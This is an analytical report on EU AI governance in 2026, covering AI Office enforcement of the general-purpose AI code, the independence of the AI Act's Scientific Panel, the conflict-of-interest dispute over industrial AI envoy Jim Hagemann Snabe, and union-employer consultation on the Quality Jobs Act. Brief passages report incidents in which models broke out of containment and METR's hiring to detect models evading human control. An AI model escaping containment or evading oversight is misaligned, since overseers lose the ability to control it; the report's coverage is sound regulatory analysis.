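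A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the law, so Meta has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties. The Commission said that companies outside the code might get more requests for information, which gives companies a reason to sign but also means that the AI Office needs enough staff to check those that don't. Consultation alone probably could not have satisfied everyone. Copyright holders found the copyright chapter too weak and xAI found it too strict, although both had ample opportunity to explain their positions.

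### The code since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). During the first year the Office relied on cooperation. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, calls its approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

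Since 2 August 2026, the Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Copyright holders had wanted this information during the drafting, and the Office is now pursuing it for them under the Act.

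Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the Commission had asked all major AI companies about their safety measures. She added that competition seemed to keep companies from investing enough time and resources in testing, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, 'major' incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. She was speaking 15 months after the code described how to test.

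Some of the code's meaning is still unsettled. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines only the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, and ends with a checklist for companies. The signatories also discuss interpretation with the AI Office in a "Signatory Taskforce". According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the taskforce met for the fourth time in July 2026. The Office told companies there that data on how people use a model can form part of the risk assessment. It also said companies could rely only in exceptional circumstances on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger to what is already available.

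The Office was fairly firm at that meeting and published a report on it. But only companies that have signed the code sit on the taskforce, where the Office explains what the code's wording requires. The campaigners who commented on the drafts are not members, although they can raise the same points in the Advisory Forum.

Critics also doubt that the Office has enough people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of both the pace of enforcement and its resources. Earlier in 2026, only 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). These officials have to check the claims of companies that know their own models far better than they do, which is why the Commission has turned to academics.

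### What academics add

A company that tests its own model chooses the test, runs it and reports the result, and it loses money if the result delays a release. A regulator can demand the report, but it also needs someone who can judge whether the test was any good. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, describes part of this work in Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. He thinks the question is under what conditions a system is reliable enough for a given task and how to measure that, rather than whether it is "intelligent".

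Quattrociocchi sits on the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office and national authorities. More than 1,000 people applied between June and September 2025, according to a university spokesman in Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*. The Commission appointed 60 of them on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began. Most work in academia, and the others come from public bodies, independent research organisations and civil society.

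The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. No country may have more than three members, and each should have at least one if it has a suitable applicant. The published list includes 11 nationals of other countries, one below the maximum. Because the rule covers nationality and not place of work, it does not guarantee links with 27 national research communities. Two of the three Italians work at Oxford and Cambridge, and five members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former researchers at one centre in Cambridge.

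The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter duties on systemic risk. At least 31 of the 60 members must agree. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert lets the Commission demand information, evaluate the model or require the company to act. The Commission does not have to do any of these things.

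The panel must go through the AI Office to get information from a company. A member in charge of a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, to propose a request. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and only the few members working on the task may see the company's answer.

So far the panel has mostly advised on the Office's own work. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, it contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to report all cases in which models had broken out of containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what the companies had changed since. When the panel met on 23 November, its members were still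 working out the scope of their first tasks, on subjects such as model evaluation, cyber risk and manipulation. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

### How independent the panel is

The regulation requires every member to be independent of AI providers. During the two-year term, members may not work for a provider, or have a contract with one if it could affect their judgement. They must also declare other relevant interests, including those of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

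These rules are stricter than those of some similar bodies. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticise the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and for not publishing its members' declarations of interests. The EU panel does publish these declarations. Its secretariat must also look for conflicts of interest, which the Commission takes into account when it assigns members to a task, so a member with ties to one company can stay off work on that company's models.

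But the ban covers only the term itself, with no waiting period before or after it. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI before they joined the panel, and Karl Tuyls worked at Google DeepMind. Former employees know how companies make decisions about safety, and some become the companies' sharpest critics, so excluding them would deprive the panel of useful knowledge. A member who hopes to join a company after the term is a bigger worry, because the declaration might not show it.

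Research funding is harder to judge. The ban refers to the expert's own employment and contracts, so it seems to allow a company grant to the expert's university. Philanthropic funding can also have ties to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind one of the largest funders of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the UN panel and donors who had financed AI companies. That report does not show a conflict on the EU panel, but the field is small and its researchers often depend on the same few funders.

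Researchers also need access to the models. METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced AI can do, tests some of them with the developers' cooperation. According to The Irish Times (2026), the Commission has hired METR to help regulators spot signs that models are evading human control. At least two panel members have worked at METR. Evaluators who publish harsh results may worry about being refused access next time, even if the developer doesn't pay them. The AI Office could reduce this dependence on developers by using its new powers to obtain access for the experts it appoints.

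The panel is closer to the Commission than its name suggests. The Commission chose its members and can dismiss them if they break the rules on independence or confidentiality, and the AI Office helps run its secretariat. One member, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, is also the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Members are paid for tasks the Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

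Ties to the Commission matter less than ties to companies when the panel judges whether a model is dangerous, but more when it has to say that the Office is too slow or has overlooked a risk. Bengio and at least three other panel members were also among the 13 experts who wrote the code. They know the text better than almost anyone, but if its list of systemic risks turns out to be too narrow, they would be reviewing their own decision. Someone who had no part in the drafting should probably lead that review.

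## The EU's industrial AI envoy: a strategy led by a business figure

On 3 June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering group Siemens, as its first special envoy for industrial AI, to advise on spreading AI through European industry. He delivered his recommendations on 30 November. They are the closest thing so far to the single-author AGI report that Negele and colleagues propose, but Siemens has a stake in the outcome. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, by contrast, excludes anyone who works for an AI provider.

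### What companies have that governments need

Companies own most of the data centres that run advanced AI, train nearly all of the leading models and provide most of the funding. A government can regulate these companies without their help, but it can hardly plan for data centres or AI in factories without knowing what they intend to build and buy. Public funding is also limited. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a plan to get businesses and public bodies to use AI, draws on about €1 billion from EU programmes for 11 sectors and depends on others to contribute more.

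Much of the AI industry is outside Europe. The EU attracted only 5 to 6 per cent of the world's private AI investment in the previous year and has less than 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity, according to Snabe's report, as cited in Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa*. The report also lists 59 advanced models from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe (including the United Kingdom), according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*.

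Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* reports that Snabe told the Financial Times European firms are in a stronger position on production data, such as sensor readings from machines and records of faulty parts. He argued that large language models learned mostly from publicly available material, whereas industrial applications depend on specialised data that companies keep private. Manufacturers will not give such data to a competitor, so the Commission wants trusted third parties to pool it while protecting each company's intellectual property. The plan works only if companies agree to contribute.

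### AI developers and AI users

"Industry" covers two groups with different interests. Developers build models and sell access to them. Users, such as a car maker or a hospital supplier, buy AI and fit it into their work. Only 13.5 per cent of EU businesses used AI when the Commission wrote its strategy, and Snabe's report puts the share at about one in five.

Developers and users disagree about contracts, because a developer gains when customers cannot easily leave, while a user wants to be able to switch models if the price goes up. They also differ over data, since a developer would like to train on a factory's records, but the factory's owner may fear that the resulting model will help its rivals. Under the AI Act, a user depends on the developer for information about a model's limits, which the developer may prefer to keep secret.

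They also disagree over public money, because developers benefit most from subsidised computing power and research, whereas manufacturers want help installing existing technology. Orgalim, a federation of European manufacturers, recommends in *Turning Europe's Industrial Genius into Scaled Adoption* that the EU spend at least 30 per cent of its proposed Competitiveness Fund on bringing advanced technology into factories. It estimates that modernising a typical factory with 200 employees costs about €2 million and takes two to three years. *AI meets industry* (2025), by the German and French employers' federations BDI and MEDEF, describes the main barrier as people's ability to integrate AI rather than the technology itself.

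Many small firms think AI is too complicated or too expensive, and the European Commission accepts that most products on the market suit larger companies. A large industrial group therefore cannot speak for all users, and Siemens is also a supplier. Startmag's *Why Europe cannot afford to fall behind in industrial AI* describes a Pringles factory in Poland where Siemens software uses sensor data to adjust the recipe.

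### How the Apply AI Strategy consulted industry

The Commission gathered views for the strategy through a public consultation, a call for evidence and 17 "structured dialogues" on particular sectors. An annex lists each dialogue's date, type of access and approximate attendance. All took place in 2025 except the first one on energy.

| Sector | Open to all | Experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Public sector | 800 (14 April) | None |
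| Mobility, transport and automotive | 400 (5 February), 500 (11 April) | None |
| Energy | 280 (20 September 2024), 250 (31 March) | None |
| Agri-food | 200 (27 March) | None |
| Climate and environment | 180 (28 April) | None |
| Healthcare | 200 (28 March) | 30 (5 June) |
| Cultural and creative sectors | 100 (7 April) | 30 (8 April) |
| Defence, security and space | None | 30 (2 April) |
| Robotics | None | 30 (12 June) |
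| Electronic communications | None | 25 (10 June) |
| Pharmaceuticals | None | 25 (24 June) |
| Manufacturing | None | 15 (29 April), 10 (20 May) |

The nine open meetings drew about 2,900 people in total, or roughly 320 each, and the eight expert meetings drew about 195, or roughly 24 each, though some people may have attended more than one. A three-hour meeting with no presentations by officials would give each of 400 participants 27 seconds to speak, or each of 25 participants about seven minutes.

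An open meeting is therefore good for finding out which problems exist and how common they are. It can bring in people the Commission has never heard of, such as a bus operator who cannot get data from vehicle manufacturers. It is a poor place to work out solutions, because there is no time for follow-up questions. The 25 or so experts on electronic communications could have compared which network data each operator was able to share and what prevented it from sharing more. They could also have challenged each other's claims, which rarely happens when hundreds of people are waiting to speak.

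The outcome of a small meeting depends heavily on who attends, and the European Commission's annex does not name any participants. This matters most in manufacturing, which has 2.2 million firms and 30 million workers in the EU. The two manufacturing meetings had at most 25 participants in total, and there was no open session alongside them. Outsiders cannot tell whether a small toolmaker or a union engineer took part, or only representatives of large companies.

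The healthcare meetings were better scheduled. About 200 people attended an open meeting in March, and some 30 experts met ten weeks later, which left time to examine what the larger group had raised. In the cultural sector, the experts met the day after the open session.

The Commission also held two high-level political dialogues. The one on 2 July included chief executives and representatives of consumers and employees, but it had only about 20 participants for eight sectors, which did not include manufacturing or robotics. After the strategy came out, the Commission planned to turn its AI Alliance into a permanent forum, the "Apply AI Alliance", through which companies, trade unions, researchers and civil society organisations can ask to join work on a sector. This should give groups that were not at the dialogues another way to take part, though only after the Commission had chosen its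 main projects.

### The terms of Snabe's appointment

The envoy's post gives one person much closer access than any of these meetings do. Snabe, a Dane who once ran the German software company SAP, advises von der Leyen and Virkkunen directly. His remit includes data centres, chips, large language models, cloud services and the use of AI in industry, and how these fit with EU law. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, he is an unpaid "special adviser" until 31 March 2027 and has a breadth and depth of experience that the Commission's own staff lack.

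The Commission said it had thoroughly checked Snabe's outside activities for conflicts of interest before appointing him. Snabe agreed to suspend his seats on the advisory board of Google Cloud and the board of C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to businesses. Cuomo (2026) reports in *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special* that he did not have to leave Siemens. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that a spokesperson also mentioned safeguards for the period after his term but gave no details when journalists asked.

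### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament, led by the Italian Brando Benifei, asked the Commission to publish Snabe's mandate, his declaration of interests and the full conflict-of-interest assessment. They also asked how it had selected him and which decisions he would have to recuse himself from. They argued that one company's interests are not those of small firms, workers, consumers or independent experts. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission is "fully behind the AI Act" and that the adviser is "there for the other side", meaning innovation (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*).

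Four transparency groups went further and asked the Commission to cancel the appointment. The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), a letter of 10 June co-signed by Corporate Europe Observatory, Transparency International EU and LobbyControl, cites the Commission's rules on special advisers. Those rules require each Commissioner to ensure that an adviser's duties do not conflict with the adviser's outside activities. The letter also cites Article 11 of the EU Staff Regulations, which bars officials and special advisers from dealing with matters in which a personal interest, particularly a financial one, could impair their independence.

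The letter lists several such interests. Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying the EU and had recently pressed it to take sectoral AI out of the AI Act. Snabe still owned C3.ai shares worth more than $4 million, and suspending his board seat does not stop him from profiting if they rise. He also sits on the board of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and owns a significant amount of its securities. He is also on the board of Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba. The Commission's announcement mentioned neither Bloom Energy nor Temasek.

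The Commission did not answer the letter for three months. On 10 September the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the failure to reply and gave the Commission until 29 September to respond, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The Ombudsman's case page of 12 November, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), concerns the alleged conflict of interest itself. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy* reports that the Ombudsman will examine whether the Commission properly identified, assessed and managed any conflict, which requires studying its documents and perhaps meeting its staff. That inquiry was unlikely to finish before Snabe delivered his recommendations 18 days later.

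The Commission's main defence is that Snabe's report is public and anyone can check it. But readers can judge only the recommendations he made, not what he left out or what he told Commissioners in private. The Commission has also refused to give members of Parliament and the news outlet Politico several documents about his appointment.

Political pressure is probably a bigger threat to an envoy's position than an Ombudsman inquiry, because the Ombudsman cannot cancel an appointment. In 2015 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not dealt properly with concerns about Edmund Stoiber, a German politician who advised its then president. In 2024, by contrast, von der Leyen had to withdraw the appointment of Markus Pieper, a member of her own party, as envoy for small businesses.

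### The blueprint of November 2026

Snabe's full report is still due in March 2027, according to Key4biz, but he delivered a "blueprint" with initial recommendations four months early because AI was advancing so quickly. He estimates that Europe has 12 to 18 months to speed up its use of AI.

The blueprint contains ten initiatives, six for industrial sectors and four for the underlying technology. The table is based on an account in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

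| Initiative | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Health | Shift from treating disease to preventing it, with more personalised care |
| Transport | Faster permits for testing autonomous vehicles; 7 per cent of Europeans using driverless vehicles by 2030 |
| Advanced manufacturing | European industrial models and AI agents as standard in large engineering firms, with support for smaller ones |
| Agri-food | An AI "co-farmer" that can work across a whole farm |
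| Defence and space | "AI-native" armed forces in every Member State; a stronger space industry |
| Robotics | European leadership from making robots to testing them in real settings |
| AI models | Models that simulate the physical world, specialised models for each sector and stronger European frontier models |
| Governance | A layer of controls that lets companies manage their AI models and agents and change suppliers |
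| Energy and computing | 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, with clean energy and stronger power grids |
| Semiconductors | A European design centre for chips used in robots and other machines; a study of advanced chip production in the EU |

Snabe also calls for simpler rules, more sharing of industrial data, faster certification of AI models and public funding that attracts private capital. The computing target would triple Europe's share of world capacity, from 5 to 15 per cent. If world capacity doubled by 2030, that would require six times as much capacity as Europe has now, and the EU's planned AI gigafactories are already late.

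The blueprint sets out the views of Snabe and his team and does not bind the Commission. Anyone can comment on it until 22 January 2027, and the Commission will review progress in March. The comment period is 53 days, including Christmas, while the Commission usually allows 12 weeks for its own initiatives. Respondents can still affect which recommendations the Commission takes up, but they did not see a draft. Von der Leyen endorsed the general direction on the day she received the text, speaking of "a clear blueprint to chart our course".

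### Whom Snabe consulted

Press accounts differ on who had a say before publication. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) lists businesses, policymakers and civil society organisations. The Commission's press release, which StartupCafe reproduces in Romanian, names industry, policymakers and social partners. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) gives the same three groups in English.

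The official wording deserves more weight, and IO+ may have reworded "social partners" as civil society. Since the social partners include employers' organisations, the release in effect mentions business twice. It does not mention consumer, digital-rights or environmental groups, though Snabe may still have spoken to some of them, since the release describes the consultation in a single sentence.

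### Signs of capture in the blueprint

Most of Snabe's agenda existed before he arrived. Eight months before his appointment, the Apply AI Strategy already included all six of his priority sectors, along with plans for manufacturing models, pooled industrial data and driverless vehicles. Siemens had also obtained much of what it wanted through ordinary lobbying. In the summer, lawmakers adopted an amendment that exempted products under the EU's machinery rules from parts of the AI Act, and Siemens was one of its leading supporters, according to Világgazdaság's *Von der Leyen nevezte ki, most fél Brüsszel ellene fordult* (2026). Siemens also belongs to European Tech Creators, a new lobby group that has met von der Leyen and hopes to meet her every quarter.

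Snabe did have access that other companies lacked. On 4 September he told all 27 Commissioners at a private seminar that the EU should worry less about winning the race to develop AI and more about using it, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС ще залага на изкуствен интелект, за да ускори икономическия растеж*. Von der Leyen said much the same in her annual address later that month. But one of the Commission's AI experts had told the Commissioners' chiefs of staff something similar a week before the seminar. Snabe may have persuaded von der Leyen, or she may have chosen him because he already agreed with her.

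Some proposals would help companies in which Snabe has an interest. If large engineering firms adopt industrial AI as standard, Siemens would gain a bigger market for its software. More data centres would give Bloom Energy more potential customers. The overlap with Bloom Energy is harder to dismiss than the one with Google Cloud, because the Commission announced no suspension of his Bloom Energy seat and his remit specifically covers data centres. Other proposals could work against these companies. Making it easier to change suppliers would weaken the hold of large technology vendors, possibly including Siemens, and Snabe would limit public funding to cases such as projects that are too risky for one company or have a strategic benefit.

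The blueprint favours large companies more clearly than it favours Siemens. *Intelligenza artificiale industriale* (maxvalle.it, 2026), by an Italian consultant who works with small firms and so has a stake in the matter, notes that the executive summary mentions small firms only once. Snabe wants industry to propose the shared data pools and help develop the tests for certifying AI models. Both ideas are practical because companies know the data and the machines, but they would also let the largest companies shape the terms on which smaller competitors get access, unless regulators and small firms take part from the start.

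The published text strongly favours established industry, but it does not prove capture by one company. The Commission could have reduced the suspicion by appointing a co-author with no company posts to work with Snabe, or by keeping him out of the work on data centres while he held Bloom Energy securities. It could still publish the assessment it made before appointing him, which would show whether it considered those securities.

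## Trade unions and employers in EU rule-making on AI at work

The EU treaties require the Commission to consult the social partners when it prepares a law on working conditions, whereas Snabe could choose whether to consult them about his blueprint. The Commission most recently used this treaty-based social dialogue for the Quality Jobs Act, a planned EU law with a chapter on AI at work.

### What unions can contribute

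Negele and colleagues define AGI by the work it could do, so a forecast that it will arrive in the 2030s is also a forecast about jobs. Unions hear from their members how AI changes that work. They can also put changes into effect through the collective agreements they negotiate with a company or a whole sector. Without any new law, such an agreement could oblige an insurer to retrain its claims handlers before an AI system takes over their files.

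industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, studied AI in manufacturing and energy companies and found risks to workers' mental health, privacy and skills. It concluded that the outcome depends on how a company introduces the technology. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, a commentary in favour of more collective bargaining, cites an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works councils there came up with designs that seemed to keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs as well. Three firms are too few to generalise from, and German works councils have stronger rights than employee bodies in many other countries.

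Unions can report only what their members can see, which is often very little. In its reply to the Commission, the European Trade Union Confederation cites an EU survey in which 62 per cent of respondents knew that their employer used digital technology to manage them (ETUC, 2026). Only 18 per cent had received a detailed explanation, and 6 per cent had seen the results of the automated analysis.

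### The evidence on jobs

The two sides disagree about how AI affects employment. The ETUC says AI is already eliminating jobs, particularly in back offices, and affects entry-level and low-skilled workers as well as highly skilled ones. It adds that 66 per cent of Europeans expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, though this is a measure of opinion rather than of actual job losses. The employers' confederation BusinessEurope (2026), apparently quoting the same survey, notes that 70 per cent think AI improves productivity and 62 per cent view its use at work positively.

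Employers worry more about a shortage of workers than a shortage of jobs. They see Europe's main problems as an ageing workforce, many people outside the labour market and a mismatch of skills, according to *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Both accounts could be true, since an insurer can cut back-office staff while a toolmaker cannot find machinists. Neither side gives a figure for the jobs AI has created or destroyed across the EU.

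There is more evidence on algorithmic management, software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work. The ETUC cites a Commission estimate that up to a quarter of EU companies used such systems by 2023. Social Europe reports on a survey of small and mid-sized EU companies, published in October 2026, in which 42 per cent used AI or algorithmic management and 36 per cent named performance monitoring as a current use. In the same survey, 49 per cent of employers did not trust these systems with decisions about staff. Social Europe also cites a study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, that links algorithmic monitoring to strain and exhaustion, though stressful workplaces may be more likely to install it.

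In line with this evidence, the Quality Jobs Act deals mainly with the jobs people keep, whereas AGI preparedness has to address the possibility that many jobs disappear. The Act's part on "just transitions" comes closest to this, covering retraining and the early involvement of workers when companies restructure.

### How the two-stage consultation works

The procedure comes from Articles 154 and 155 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It is compulsory whenever the Commission wants to propose a law in the field of social policy, which includes working conditions, health and safety at work, and workers' right to information from their employer. Pay and the right to strike are outside the EU's power to legislate in this field. The consultation has these steps:

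1. The Commission asks the social partners about the possible direction of EU action. They can reply that the EU should do nothing.
2. If the Commission still thinks that the EU should act, it consults them again, this time on the content of the proposal. They send back an opinion or a recommendation.
3. At either stage, the social partners can tell the Commission that they want to negotiate with each other instead. They then have nine months, unless they and the Commission agree on an extension.
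4. If they reach an agreement, they can carry it out through their own national members. If the subject falls within the EU's powers over social policy, they can also jointly ask the Commission to propose that the Council make it binding in all Member States.
5. If they do not negotiate, or the talks fail, the Commission can make its own proposal, which goes through Parliament and the Council like most other laws.

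Negotiation gives each side a veto over the text, because both must sign the agreement. It also removes Parliament's power to amend the text, since the treaty only requires that Parliament be informed. A union with many supporters in Parliament therefore has less reason to negotiate than one that expects to lose the vote there.

The Commission also ran an open consultation on the Quality Jobs Act, a four-week call for evidence in September 2026, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Quality Jobs Act* (2026). A union was one respondent among many there, and no respondent could turn a reply into a negotiation. Trade unions sent only about 4 per cent of the replies to the Commission's open consultation on its own law-making. By contrast, they made up 12 of the 34 EU-level organisations, or 35 per cent, that took part in the first stage on the Quality Jobs Act, according to the European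 Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The other 22 were employers' organisations, but the Commission does not count votes, and an agreement needs both sides.

### What the Commission asked about AI

The first stage ran from 4 December 2025 to 29 January 2026. It came with a "Quality Jobs Roadmap", a non-binding plan that the Commission had prepared with about 200 unions and employers' organisations in more than 50 discussions across the Member States, according to the European Parliament's *Quality jobs roadmap*. The Commission asked whether it had identified the right problems, whether the EU should act on them, and whether the social partners wanted to negotiate. AI and algorithmic management were one of five subjects, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, just transitions, and enforcement.

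Pape describes gaps in existing law. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system and to ensure human oversight, but it places most duties on the companies that provide the systems. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is unclear about when an employer may monitor staff. The Platform Work Directive has stricter rules, but they protect only people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers.

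Suppose a warehouse uses a program to rank its packers by speed and sends the slowest home early. The program may be too simple to count as AI under the AI Act. Data protection law may let a packer see the data behind the ranking, but it does not determine whether the speed target is reasonable. A food courier working through an app would have more protection than the packer.

The second stage had been due in spring 2026, according to the European Commission's *Quality Jobs Roadmap highlights key role of social partners and social dialogue* (2025). It began on 20 July and lasted ten weeks. On AI, the Commission now asked how to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and how to protect employees from excessive monitoring. It did not commit to a legal form, and DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether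 it would propose one directive or several.

### Where unions and employers disagree

Both sides replied to the first stage in the last week of January 2026, and both claimed that the Commission's document supported them. BusinessEurope praised the Commission for recognising that the EU already has a comprehensive framework for AI at work, while the ETUC wrote that the Commission had acknowledged substantial loopholes in that framework.

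| Subject | ETUC | BusinessEurope |
|---|---|---|
| Existing EU law on AI at work | Covers the risks only in part | Is sufficient |
| What the EU should do | Pass binding rules that keep humans in control | Explain existing rules, invest in skills and cut costs for small firms |
| Training | A right to training during working hours | Public and private investment, without a new right |
| Collective bargaining | The law should promote it | It should remain voluntary, with no target for how many workers it covers |
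| Negotiations on the Act | Conditions do not exist | Ready to explore them |

BusinessEurope argues that new obligations would slow the use of AI in Europe and widen the productivity gap with other regions. It lists ten EU laws that already govern AI at work and wants a single tool that sets out what they require. It also warns that new rules would disrupt processes that work, because algorithmic management includes much more than AI and many companies already use it routinely. It adds that AI can make some jobs safer and make it cheaper to adapt a workplace for people with disabilities.

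A guide to ten overlapping laws would help a small firm without a legal department, but it could not give workers a right that none of the ten contains. The ETUC has the better case here, because Parliament's research service describes much the same gaps. Employers are more convincing when they warn against copying the Platform Work Directive, because the EU wrote it for companies that manage nearly all their work through an app, and the risks are different in a hospital that uses software to draw up its rota.

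The last row of the table shows that the ETUC, which represents workers, refused to negotiate, although the organisation that opposes new rules was willing to talk. The previous attempt may explain the refusal. Unions and employers negotiated on telework and the right to disconnect (the right to ignore work messages outside working hours) for 13 months in 2022 and 2023, and according to the ETUC the employers withdrew at the final stage. The Commission then had to start a two-stage consultation on the same subject, which ended in 2025 without a law.

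Under the treaty rules, a negotiation would also have given BusinessEurope a veto over the text and delayed any proposal by up to nine months, while the ETUC could hope for more from Parliament. The ETUC may have judged that BusinessEurope, which sees no need for new rules, would not sign an agreement containing any. But BusinessEurope's offer to negotiate was not necessarily a delaying tactic. It has long preferred agreements between the social partners to legislation, and it suggested holding some of the talks within their existing work programme.

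Unions and employers can reach agreement when both want it. In central government administrations, they have signed a European agreement on digitalisation that covers telework and the right to disconnect. The ETUC presents it as proof that employers, too, see the value of binding standards. But unlike many private employers, governments don't compete with American companies, and that competition is the main concern in BusinessEurope's reply.

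The ETUC remained critical in the second stage. In a statement republished by industriAll Europe, it said the Commission had picked the right issues but was not ambitious enough, and that voluntary measures would not bring the necessary change. BusinessEurope had already said at an April seminar, described in its *Quality jobs in Europe* (2026), that Europe does not need more social regulation.

### Parliament's request and the position in December 2026

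The European Parliament cannot propose laws, but Article 225 of the same treaty allows it to ask the Commission for a proposal. In December 2025, while the first stage was under way, it asked for a directive on digitalisation, AI and algorithmic management at work. The directive would guarantee transparency, human oversight and data protection, and give workers a right to information and consultation. According to Pape, the directive would also protect their autonomy, mental health and free time.

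The Commission replied that it would respond with a legislative act, "pending the conclusions of the consultation of the social partners". Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work, European Commission keeps its intentions vague* quotes the letter, and its headline seems fair. But the Commission had little alternative, because promising a particular law during the first stage would have made the consultation pointless.

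Parliament's position on retraining is less clear. BusinessEurope wrote on 27 January 2026 that Parliament had twice rejected calls for a directive on just transitions, most recently that month. Pape reports that Parliament called for such a directive in January 2026, including an individual right to training during working hours. Pape's account is probably more reliable on what Parliament adopted, because it comes from Parliament's own research service.

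Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for jobs and social rights, said at a conference in October that guidance can be useful but that "rules are how we make sure that these rights remain a reality". Parliament's centre-left S&D Group, which is campaigning for binding standards, reported the remark in its press release *S&D Conference on Quality Jobs*. The remark suggests that she had settled on legislation, though the other Commissioners also have to agree.

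The social partners could have opened negotiations after the second stage ended on 28 September, but the Commission's plan to publish its own proposal suggests that they did not. According to Social Europe, Mînzatu hoped for adoption in early December 2026, but there was no public report of a proposal at the start of that month. The Commission had by then spent a year on the file, whereas Negele and colleagues allow six months for an entire AGI report.

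The stages that follow will take longer. The Platform Work Directive went through the same procedure in 2021. mind's *EU*, a news item from the time, reported that the second stage was to lead to an agreement or, failing that, a Commission proposal by the end of the year. The Commission made its proposal that December, and Member States had until December 2026 to write the resulting directive into national law. At the same pace, workers would benefit from the Quality Jobs Act in late 2031. By then, Negele and colleagues estimate, AGI might already exist.

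### Decisions on which unions have no right to be heard

The treaty procedure in Article 154 covers only social policy, so it does not require the Commission to consult unions when it plans data centres, subsidises chip production, chooses which industries should adopt AI first or assesses a security threat. Such decisions could affect employment more than any rule on monitoring. If the EU subsidises driverless lorries, unions can later be consulted on how haulage companies treat the remaining drivers, but they have no right to be consulted on the subsidy.

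industriAll Europe ran into this problem in April 2025, when the Commission presented its AI Continent Action Plan. The federation welcomed the investment in computing but complained that the plan contained nothing on AI in the workplace and concentrated on AI specialists, although all workers would need training. It also "insisted" on a place for the social partners in the dialogues on the forthcoming Apply AI Strategy. It had to insist because the Commission was free to invite whom it liked.

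The ETUC wants to extend union involvement to all legislation that may affect employment rights, including the Commission's packages to simplify EU rules. That would cover much of the industrial policy now made without consultation, but almost any economic law affects employment somehow. If each one needed two consultation stages of eight to ten weeks, employers could reasonably complain that law-making was too slow.

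### The Economic and Social Committee's answer

The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil society organisations, proposes a less demanding solution. In January 2026 it adopted its opinion on the European Commission's Apply AI Strategy by 212 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The opinion calls on the Commission to involve the social partners, civil society and small firms "formally and systematically" in the governance of AI. The committee wants them to have a say in both the design and the work of bodies including the AI Office, the AI Board, the planned AI observatory and the Apply AI Alliance.

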